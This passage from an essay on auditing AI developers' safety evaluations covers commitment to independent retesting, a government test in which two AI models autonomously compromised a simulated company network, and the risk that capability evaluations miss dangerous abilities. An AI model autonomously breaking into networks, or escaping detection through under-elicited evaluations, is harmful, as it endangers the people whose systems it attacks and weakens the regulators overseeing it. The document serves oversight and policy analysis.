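If we treat a developer's safety team as the auditor, METR's embedded staff resemble the knowledgeable reviewer. A rule that an outside body must fully retest every third model, whatever the developer reported, would be a commitment. Gao and colleagues find that the case for commitment is stronger when inspections take a lot of resources, because a reviewer who decides after seeing the report will be tempted to skip them. That may well apply to AI, where a thorough test takes a lot of computing power and expert time. Narrowing an assessor's scope also strengthens the case for commitment, because the assessor then has less knowledge on which to base a judgement.

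The model also depends on the auditor losing something when an inspection exposes a mistake. If that loss, *L*, is zero, the auditor makes no effort under either system, and the inspector has to find every problem alone. A developer's safety team would need a comparable reason to make an effort, such as a rule that its company must withdraw an AI model if outsiders find a serious danger that the assessment missed.

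### A danger shown and a danger not found

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, said its independent test supported OpenAI's "Critical" cyber-risk rating for two of the company's models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A sceptic might have seen the rating as an advertisement for how powerful the models were. The institute tested them on its hardest simulated company network, which had no deliberately planted way in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, it reported that both had compromised the network without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

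The models' safeguards were off during the test, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the test doesn't show how much damage they would do in the hands of ordinary users. But it makes it hard to argue that OpenAI invented the danger to attract attention.

In November, by contrast, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model had not crossed the higher of the company's two biology thresholds, which concerns new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

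Outsiders can't settle this question the way the institute settled the cyber one, because a model can safely attack a simulated network, but nobody can responsibly have one develop a new weapon as a test. Evaluators have to use substitutes, such as questions and partial tasks, and a poor result may only mean that they failed to draw out the model's full ability. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises developers for sometimes withholding tools that a model needs or letting it give up too early, and for seldom publishing enough for outsiders to judge how good the testing was.

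A test that misses a dangerous ability misleads the regulator as much as a lie would, so the earlier limit of one unsafe model in eleven applies to honest mistakes too. If the tests miss the ability 30 per cent of the time, a reassuring result lowers the chance of danger from 10 per cent to only about 3 per cent. That is still too high for the regulator to approve the model, even if the developer reported its results honestly.
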